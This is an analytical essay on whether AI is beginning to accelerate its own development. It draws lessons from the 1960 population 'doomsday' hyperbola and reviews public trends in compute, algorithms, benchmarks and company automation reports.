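| 2026 | $0.76 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 2030 | $3.7 trillion | 9.5% |
| 2032 | $8.1 trillion | 19% |
| 2034 | $18 trillion | 38% |

Somewhere in the lower half of the table, the trend becomes implausible unless AI has made the economy grow much faster. Halperin makes this argument in the interview with Benzell and Fradkin. He expected spending of about a trillion dollars by 2030 and said growth could not continue at that scale. Using *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, he concluded that AI would not reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks until about 2033. The paper's model leaves out AI's own contribution to research. His spending figure also looks too low, since the five companies alone would pass a trillion dollars in 2027 at their recent growth rate.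 The limit depends on the share of economic output that investors will commit, which nobody knows.

Reaching the limit would slow the growth of computing without stopping it. The computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually, and better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of that. If spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at 5%, the yearly factor would fall to 1.49 × 1.05, or about 1.6. Extending the old trend five years past the limit would therefore overestimate the computing power sold in the fifth year about tenfold.

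Faster economic growth would raise the limit, but perhaps by less than expected. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 make total output grow by 30% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but spending on AI already grows faster. If that spending stayed a constant share of such an economy, computing would grow about 1.9-fold a year, still below today's rate. Economic growth could be even faster if the robots' owners also used AI to improve technology.

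How much AI will add to output is the least certain link in this loop. Wachter and Wachter show that existing forecasts differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects decades of progress within years. Wachter and Wachter instead infer companies' expectations from how much they invest, which implies a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This method measures what the companies believe, and they could be wrong.

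### Slow construction, power and land

We can't tell from an eigenvalue above 1 how soon the acceleration will arrive. New chips take much longer to arrive than new algorithms, and Ord points out that the gap is especially long if the chips need a new manufacturing method. In the two-sector example, software would go through many rounds of improvement before better chips arrived. Software's own elasticity is only 0.8, so progress would slow during the wait and pick up again once the chips came. Someone who measured software during the wait might wrongly conclude that the feedback was too weak to accelerate progress.

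Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and look at the returns than to commit to a thousandfold one. If each tenfold step takes two years, computing grows about 3.2-fold a year. If each step takes three years because larger projects take longer, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year, even if every step succeeds.

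Electricity supply has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Five more years at this rate would bring six doublings, taking a one-gigawatt site to 64 gigawatts, about an eighth of the average electricity use of the United States. Companies can spread computing over many sites, but they would still have to build the power plants. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* nevertheless finds that continued growth in investment, hardware and energy is feasible until 2030, and describes a change in investor sentiment or tighter regulation as a more credible reason for an earlier break.

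Over a longer period, land and natural resources could matter more than construction, because AI and robots can supply more labour and machines but not more land. Halperin expects natural resources to become the scarce input in an economy where AI does the work. If natural resources have a weight of 10% in production, doubling everything else raises output by only 87%, and the chip production loop falls below the threshold. To make up the difference, technology would have to raise output by about 7% for every doubling of workers and machines. Forethought thinks it probably would, because innovation has more than compensated for scarce raw materials in the past.

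## What does it mean when a fitted curve reaches infinity?

Several of the equations for AI and chip research reach infinity after a few years or about a decade. Algorithms and chips can't become infinitely good, so a forecaster has to decide what such an equation is still useful for. In a well-known precedent from 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

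### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption about animal populations, that growth slows as numbers rise because the animals compete for food. They suggested that humans could be an exception. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and raise their living standards. On that assumption, the growth rate rises with the population N:

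(dN/dt)/N = a · N^(1/m)

Here a and m are constants to estimate from data. The solution is

N(t) = C / (t* − t)^m

where C is another constant and t* is the date at which N becomes infinite. The equation has the same form as the one for AI that does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with people in place of algorithmic efficiency and 1/m in place of λ − β.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted them best. Their result was

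N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by only about 7%. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave the date a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

For 1960, the bottom of the fraction is 66.87^0.99, or about 64, which gives 2.8 billion people. For 2020, it is 6.87^0.99, or about 6.7, which gives 27 billion. The table compares the formula with the years in which the population reached each billion. Those years come from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, except for the 2023 figure, which comes from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

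| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion | 3.6% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | under 8 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% |

For about three decades, the formula's population forecasts were, if anything, too low. Umpleby checked them in a 1987 paper, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

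The failure showed much earlier in the growth rate. The formula needed the rate to keep rising, but according to Johansen and Sornette, it peaked at 2.1% in 1970 and then fell. The lag between the growth rate and the level probably explains why accounts of the failure disagree. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates growth's departure from the hyperbola to the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. *Hominid evolution* (2010), which used a later date for the singularity, still found no clear deviation in 2010. Someone who watches only the level of a quantity can miss a change in its growth for decades.

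### Which part of the loop failed

The formula describes a feedback loop in which more people develop better technology, and better technology supports more people. Technology kept increasing the population as long as better food supplies and medicine lowered death rates while birth rates stayed high, but then birth rates fell. According to Cohen, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

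Technology could have supported faster population growth but no longer produced it, even though food had not run out and people were still inventing things. One elasticity in the feedback path fell, which weakened the whole path. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this is why the expected singularity never came, and that AI could repair the loop because it would let money produce researchers without more children.

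Von Foerster and colleagues had stated a conditional result, that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They also proposed keeping the population constant by reducing the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, concludes that von Foerster never believed in the date. The formula failed as a forecast, but von Foerster and colleagues had correctly identified the birth rate as what could stop the acceleration.

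### How to estimate the date

The calculation is easiest when m is 1, which is very close to the fitted value. The formula then becomes N = C/(t* − t), and turning it upside down gives

1/N = (t* − t)/C

Under steady hyperbolic growth, 1/N plotted against time is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. Yakovenko recommends this plot because a ruler is then enough to find the date.

Two observations are enough for a rough estimate. The population was 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, so 1/N fell from 1/2 to 1/3 in 33 years, a drop of 1/6. At the same rate, it would fall the remaining 1/3 in another 66 years and reach zero in 2026, the same year that von Foerster and colleagues found with 24 observations. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs.

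| Observations | Estimated date of infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 billion in 1804 and 2 billion in 1927 | 2050 |
| 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960 | 2026 |
| 3 billion in 1960 and 4 billion in 1974 | 2016 |
| 4 billion in 1974 and 5 billion in 1987 | 2039 |
| 5 billion in 1987 and 6 billion in 1999 | 2059 |
| 6 billion in 1999 and 8.06 billion in 2023 | 2093 |

The date moves because it depends almost entirely on the current growth rate. For any value of m, the growth rate of a hyperbola is g = m/(t* − t), and solving for the date gives

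t* = t + m/g

With m = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the estimated date t* is always 50 years away. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate g rises just fast enough to keep t* fixed. If growth is exponential, g stays constant and t* moves one year later every year. If growth is slower than exponential, t* moves later by more than a year every year. Between the estimates for 1987 and 1999, t* moved 20 years later in only 12 years, so population growth was by then slower than exponential.

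A forecaster can check any hyperbola this way by re-estimating the date whenever new data arrive. The check works best on a series with little random variation, since a 10% error in g changes the remaining time by about 10%.

### Why the exponent matters so much

The remaining time is also proportional to m. Raising m from 1 to 1.1 delays the date by 10% of the time left, or five years if growth is 2% a year. For AI that does all the research, m is 1/(λ − β). In the earlier example with λ = 1, β = 2/3 and efficiency tripling each year, m is 3 and the equation reaches infinity after 2.7 years. If β were 3/4 instead, a difference much too small for anyone to measure for AI, m would be 4 and the date would come almost a year later.

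A fit has to estimate m and t* together, and an error in one can largely offset an error in the other. Johansen and Sornette fitted the population data up to 1998 using three fixed dates, and Yakovenko reports that they found exponents of 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. The later dates fitted recent centuries better and early ones worse. When Johansen and Sornette estimated the date as well, they got 2078 with an exponent of 1.9. They warn that many combinations of date and exponent fit almost equally well, with typical errors that differ by at most a few percent.

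Von Foerster and colleagues gave an error of five and a half years, which covers only the uncertainty of the constants. It assumes that growth stays hyperbolic, so it excludes the possibility that growth would stop being hyperbolic, as it did.

They thought the extrapolation was fairly safe because, counting years from the time of Christ, the date was only about 4% beyond their last observation. But the extrapolation was enormous when measured in doublings, since their formula had the population doubling about five times in almost two thousand years and then infinitely many times in the remaining 67. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time would have fallen from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Nothing in the data showed that people could multiply that fast.

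Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. Yakovenko's newer data suggest that her error would have been much larger. He finds that until about 1700 population followed a much slower, but still accelerating, curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added per year quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the date moved 1,100 years earlier. So a break in a trend can make the date earlier as well as later.

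Yakovenko's own fit for 1700 to 2000 puts the singularity in 2030. Since population has fallen below that hyperbola in this century, he replaces the singularity with a peak of about 8.2 billion people in the same year, only 2% more than in 2023. The peak is much less certain than the slowdown itself, because he chose the shape of the curve near it to keep 1/N above zero, and the data so far cover only one side of the peak.

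### Later fits to population and output

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation for the population hyperbola. A larger population produces more ideas, and any number of people can use each one. For most of history, better technology in turn allowed more people to survive. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which is the case m = 1. Kremer also compared societies isolated from one another and found faster technological change in those that started with more people. This comparison is better evidence for feedback than a curve that fits a single history well, because that fit could have other causes.

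World economic output rose even more steeply than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that output followed a hyperbola with m = 2 from year 1 to 1973. Output is population times income per person, so this is what one would expect if each of those had followed a hyperbola with m = 1.

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes a similar history without a singularity. Hanson divided the past two million years into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, and fitted a separate exponential to each. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next mode would double output within days or weeks. Hanson considered this weak evidence because it relies on only two transitions.

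When the data are sparse, Hanson's chain of ever steeper exponentials looks much like a hyperbola. But a hyperbola implies that growth should be speeding up now, while Hanson's account allows growth to stay steady for a long time and then change suddenly, with little warning in the trend. World growth did not keep accelerating after the early 1970s, which fits Hanson's account better.

Johansen and Sornette tried to narrow down the date. They added waves to the hyperbola that shorten as the singularity approaches, and fitted the resulting curve to eight versions of the population data. Seven versions gave dates of 2052 plus or minus ten years. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a significantly different result, so the estimate depended on a few recent observations. The curve also had seven adjustable constants, which is a lot for such a short series. For the original data, the best fit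 reached infinity in 2056 but another reached it in 2079, so the real uncertainty is larger than ten years.

They interpreted the singularity as a sign that growth would change to a new kind, not that the population would become infinite. They took the 1970 peak in the growth rate as the beginning of that change. The peak came about 80 years before their date for the singularity, which they point out is only 4% of the period they studied. But 80 years is longer than almost any technology forecast covers. Their interpretation is also hard to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would fit it.

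David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added random shocks to a feedback model of world output since 10,000 BCE. Each shock changes the level from which all later growth proceeds, so every simulated history reaches infinity at a different time. The model therefore gives a probability distribution over dates, with a median of 2047. Roodman saw the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limited natural resources, and that long-run growth has been unstable. He did not take it literally. He thought the longer history makes both a great acceleration and a collapse more plausible than a century of fairly steady growth would suggest.

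### Information technology over the long run

Over a long enough period, trends in computing may not be exponential either. *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six data series on storing, sending and processing information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. The tests rejected exponential growth in all six series but did not reject growth with falling doubling times.

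A test's failure to reject a hyperbola does not show that computing follows one. Over such long periods, one kind of machine replaced another several times, and faster growth after each replacement would also produce falling doubling times, much as in Hanson's history. The main lesson for forecasters is that the steady doubling of Moore's law may be part of a longer trend that was accelerating long before AI contributed to it.

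### Growth that is very fast but never infinite

Ord examines which growth equations have a singularity. In the earlier equations for AI research, dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, the level of technology. Ord shows that all superexponential growth in these equations ends in a singularity only because economists chose to use powers.

He starts with the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

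t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. Equivalently, one can add up the lengths of successive doublings, which the table describes for several functions.

| dA/dt is proportional to | Length of successive doublings | Reaches infinity at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | each 41% longer than the last | no |
| A | all equal | no |
| A · log A | shrink roughly as 1/n | no |
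| A · (log A)² | shrink roughly as 1/n² | yes |
| A^1.1 | each 7% shorter than the last | yes |
| A² | each half as long as the last | yes |

The third row is superexponential, because each doubling is shorter than the last. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. Ord thinks such an equation could apply to AI. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to log A because more colleagues means more people to learn from, total progress is proportional to A · log A. Ord acknowledges that even slight duplication of work or slightly harder problems would push growth out of this narrow range.

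Such growth can be fast even without a singularity. If A starts at 2 and follows the third row, the first 100 doublings together take less than seven times as long as the first one. They would multiply A by about 10³⁰, but physical limits would almost certainly stop the growth before then, so in this example it hardly matters in practice whether the curve reaches infinity.

The distinction matters more when someone tries to infer a date from a rising growth rate. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows faster and faster but never reaches infinity. Under the formula t* = t + m/g, with m = 1, the estimated remaining time falls from ten months to five and then to 3.3, and it keeps falling by smaller amounts without reaching zero. On a true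 hyperbola, it would fall by one month each month and reach zero after ten months.

### What this means for models of self-improving AI

Ord proves that there can be no singularity if rounds of improvement can't become shorter than some fixed minimum. This result is part of a more general theorem. For a singularity to occur, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up without limit.

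Neither condition can make up for the other. If the time per round shrinks only as 1/n, no amount of progress per round produces a singularity. If it shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, a small and declining amount of progress per round is enough. Ord considers it very unlikely that the time per round can approach zero, so a real acceleration could follow one of the earlier equations closely for many doublings, then depart from it once the rounds stop getting shorter.

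Whether there is a singularity depends on f(A) at levels of A that no one has reached, so Ord concludes that data from a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. A total elasticity above 1 is evidence that growth is accelerating now, but it can still fall below 1 later, as the link from technology to population growth did.

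### Quantities that can become infinite

Population can't be infinite, but some measures can. Suppose a machine has a 4% chance of failing in each hour of work, and engineers lower this by one percentage point a year. The average time between failures rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100. After four years it is infinite, because the machine no longer fails. The time between failures follows a hyperbola, while its inverse, the failure rate, falls in a straight line.

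Ord points out that METR's time horizon resembles this measure. If the time horizon became infinite, AI would complete the kinds of task tested with perfect reliability, however long they were. The AI could still be poor at other work or need a great deal of computing power. A hyperbola fitted to an AI benchmark may therefore describe a system that is approaching a perfect score without an explosion in ability.

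If a measure A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, so Ord's test gives the same answer on either scale. But whether growth counts as superexponential depends on the scale, because A can grow exponentially while its logarithm rises in a straight line.

### What the date tells a forecaster

If a quantity can't be infinite, the equation has to fail before t*, the date when the curve reaches infinity, but the equation doesn't determine how much earlier it will fail. The population growth rate began to depart from the formula in 1970, 57 years before t*.

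Growth can still be very fast before then. With m = 1, the quantity doubles whenever half of the remaining time passes, and it grows tenfold if the equation holds until 90% of the time has passed. The population formula stayed accurate for about half of the time between 1960 and the date when it reaches infinity, so it correctly forecast one doubling. With m = 3, as in the earlier example for AI, growth would be eightfold after half of the time and 1,000-fold after 90%. An AI forecast that failed as early as the population formula did would still have correctly predicted the eightfold growth.

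A fitted curve can also fail because growth becomes faster than the curve predicts. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from another equation, using an approximation that is valid only while the population is small. Near the singularity, the approximation no longer holds, and the original equation gives even faster growth. In Yakovenko's data, the slow curve that had fitted thousands of years stopped fitting around 1700 because growth sped up.

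To judge how far to trust a hyperbola, a forecaster has to examine the feedback behind it and estimate how large the quantity can grow before part of that feedback weakens. For population, the important part was the number of children people wanted. For AI, possible limits include the supply of chips for experiments and the time each training run takes, and both could begin to slow growth well before the date when the fitted curve reaches infinity.

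## Does the public record show self-acceleration?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, some public measurements of AI progress should already have changed. Several have, but the trend line alone doesn't show why. The date of the change and the growth in inputs to AI development are often better evidence of the cause than the change itself.

### What self-acceleration should leave in the data

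Each step of the feedback loop should leave a trace, but each trace can have other causes.

| Expected trace | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency or chip performance per dollar grows faster | A new training method, or chipmakers who accept lower profits |
| Progress speeds up although staff and computing grow no faster | Larger purchases of training data, or computing that developers move from experiments into one very large training run |
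| Each generation of models helps researchers more than the last | Researchers who have learned to use AI better, or who have become more optimistic about it |
| Chips cost more to rent, because better algorithms make each one more useful | Demand from customers that factories can't meet |

The traces should also appear in a particular order, because AI has to make researchers more productive before it can make algorithms improve faster. A bend in the trend that came before AI was useful in research must have another cause.

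A total can also grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the combined revenue of leading AI companies as an example. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, overall growth would have risen towards tenfold even if both companies had kept to their old rates.

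Todd wrote soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but outside analysts estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd considered four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and faster research with the help of AI. He found chance and the large training run most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger, and a developer can't make every new model five times larger than the last.

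### Epoch AI's test of four measures

The most detailed public test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures of capability, mostly with data from 2023 onwards: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

Epoch AI built the last two indices with a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

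1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. By estimating these numbers for all questions and models together, Epoch AI could put models on one scale even when they had taken different tests.

It then fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Score after t years | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
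| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for all others | constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | the data determine where it bends | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, and faster if p is larger |
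| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable constants usually fits past data better, even when it forecasts badly. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024, forecast the following months and calculated the errors. It then added one observation and repeated these steps until the data ran out. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

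Epoch AI tested how stable the ranking was by dropping observations one at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series. A curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example with only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

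Three of the four measures had sped up, and the two separate lines forecast them best. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress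 in other skills may not have sped up as much.

AI's own research probably didn't cause the change, because the change came too early. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the code at leading developers. Within a few months, these developers began to give models more computing time per answer and to train them much more heavily on problems with checkable answers. People worked out these methods largely without AI's help, though AI may have helped to keep up the faster pace since then.

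Fitting two separate lines also relied on hindsight. By 2026 it was clear which models were reasoning models, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that a second, steeper line was about to begin.

### Why a break looks like a hyperbola at first

A structural break and a hyperbola can be almost indistinguishable when the acceleration is recent. Suppose that a score rises by eight points a year for two years and then by 20 points a year. The hyperbola

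y = 24t / (5 − t)

passes through the same scores after two and three years.

| Years | Line with one break | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 26 | 24 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 |
| 3.5 | 46 | 56 |
| 4 | 56 | 96 |
| 5 | 76 | infinite |

For three years the hyperbola and the broken line never differ by more than about two points, which is well within the usual variation between models. Six months later they differ by ten. If growth is this steep, a forecaster can therefore tell them apart fairly quickly, but not with data that end soon after the bend. The difference shows first in the slope. After three years the hyperbola is rising by 30 points a year and the broken line by 20.

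METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result a year later, because METR's data covered a longer period and included only the first few reasoning models.

### The scale decides what counts as acceleration

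Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so its exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it had used hours instead, even the old trend would count as acceleration.

The natural scale for detecting self-acceleration is one on which steady research produces a straight line, and the ECI comes fairly close. It rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Only an upward bend would suggest faster growth than that.

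The logarithm of the time horizon may be less suitable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

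This changes the timing of the acceleration. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The horizon doubled a little less than every four months in both periods. But the first period includes most of the easy stretch, so the same number of doublings required less improvement. Measured by difficulty, progress was faster in the second period, when AI had begun to help with research. The evidence is weak, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the low end, the horizon would have doubled only every six months in the second period.

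### How METR's time horizon has changed

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table gives doubling times in days. For the longest period, the new estimate still uses the old results for three early models.

| Models released | With the old 170 tasks | With the new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| from 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| from 2024 | 109 | 89 |

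The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. Steady acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up in 2024, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow period before it.

The new tasks also made progress look faster, although the AI models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR had measured how long people take for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

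Errors in these human times affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) tried other assumptions about the times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November. Some shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those people would have finished sooner than average people, and the trend would look too slow.

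In spring 2026 the measure reached its upper limit. METR warned in May that results above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Todd, the longest task would take a person about 30 hours, and he estimated from other scores that Mythos had a horizon of around 40 hours. So for several months the published trend could not have reliably shown even a sharp acceleration.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential growth in some capabilities, with weaker results on tasks that need judgement. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. This would matter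 for the feedback, because designing good tests is part of AI research.

The ECI shows a stronger hint of a second bend. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the extrapolated trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the 2024 bend, this one would have come when AI was already doing a good deal of research. But a larger training run could also explain it, as with Mythos.

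### Chips and algorithms

Chip performance per dollar shows no sign of growing faster than before. Epoch AI puts its growth since 2023 at 49% a year, which matches the average for Nvidia's chips over nine years. This trend is the closest to the original Moore's law, and AI-designed circuits would affect it only after chips that contain them reach customers. OpenAI described its improved circuits in November 2026, so any effect on the trend is still to come.

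Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales of computing power have grown more slowly since the surge of 2023. Total capacity has grown faster than sales, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

Both series measure calculations per second, not the amount of work AI can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much work the world's chips can do when running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI researchers that developers could run may therefore have grown considerably faster than the usual chip figures imply. The estimate covers only one year, so it gives no earlier growth rate for comparison.

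Algorithmic efficiency should respond to automated research first, but its public record is the weakest. To calculate it, researchers need to know how much compute developers use for training, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is little data on this since 2024. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell how much of a new model's improvement came from better algorithms. Suppose a model has 15 times the effective compute of its predecessor. If its training run used five times as much compute, algorithms improved threefold, but if it used only three times as much, they improved fivefold, which would be a large acceleration.

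The available estimates of threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly growth come from different methods and cover different parts of a model's development, so they don't form a rising series.

Prices are easier to observe. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost at which AI could reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) put this at six times the pace of computing, which fits the 49% figure if one counts how often each price halves. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.5 a year, leaving roughly ninefold for better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins together. But even a steep fall doesn't show acceleration if its rate is constant.

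Todd reports that the price of renting chips, which had been falling by around 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI workers get better faster than factories can add chips, each chip becomes more valuable, and its rent should rise. But demand from ordinary customers of the new coding agents would also have raised rents, so the increase is evidence that AI had become more useful, but not that it was improving itself.

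| Series | Latest rate | Has it bent? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | up 49% a year | no sign of it |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | up 2.5-fold a year | yes, downwards after 2023 |
| Total AI computing power | up 3.3-fold a year | no clear bend so far |
| Capacity to run AI agents | up 4.6-fold in one year | too little data |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | up about 3-fold a year | unknown since 2024 |
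| Cost of a fixed test score | down 13-fold a year | no clear bend so far |
| METR's time horizon | doubles every three to four months | yes, upwards around 2024 |
| ECI | 174 points in November 2026 | yes, upwards in 2024 and perhaps again in late 2026 |

### What companies publish about automation

AI companies report large increases in automation, but their figures are hard to convert into an estimate of how much faster research is going. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If people would otherwise have done all of that work, and AI now does it instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The gain is smaller if some of that 26% is work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

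The same calculation shows why the share of code written by AI is less informative. AI writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If writing code used to take a quarter of researchers' time, AI has saved them about 20% of their total working time, which would also make research only 1.25 times as fast. The share can't rise much further, so it will soon stop tracking improvements in AI.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. News coverage such as *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days' work by AI for each day's work by a person. Popular AI's *OpenAI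 now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that the figure measures how long agents run rather than what they achieve.

The ratio could be wrong in either direction. METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent can get more done in an hour than a person. But agents also spend hours on attempts that fail. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its indicators, because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

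OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, covers more of the process. It sorts the indicators into inputs, such as the use of agents, and outputs, including lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the ECI. But code and experiments are inputs in the feedback equations. They speed up progress only if researchers learn enough from them, so of these three outputs, only the ECI measures progress itself.

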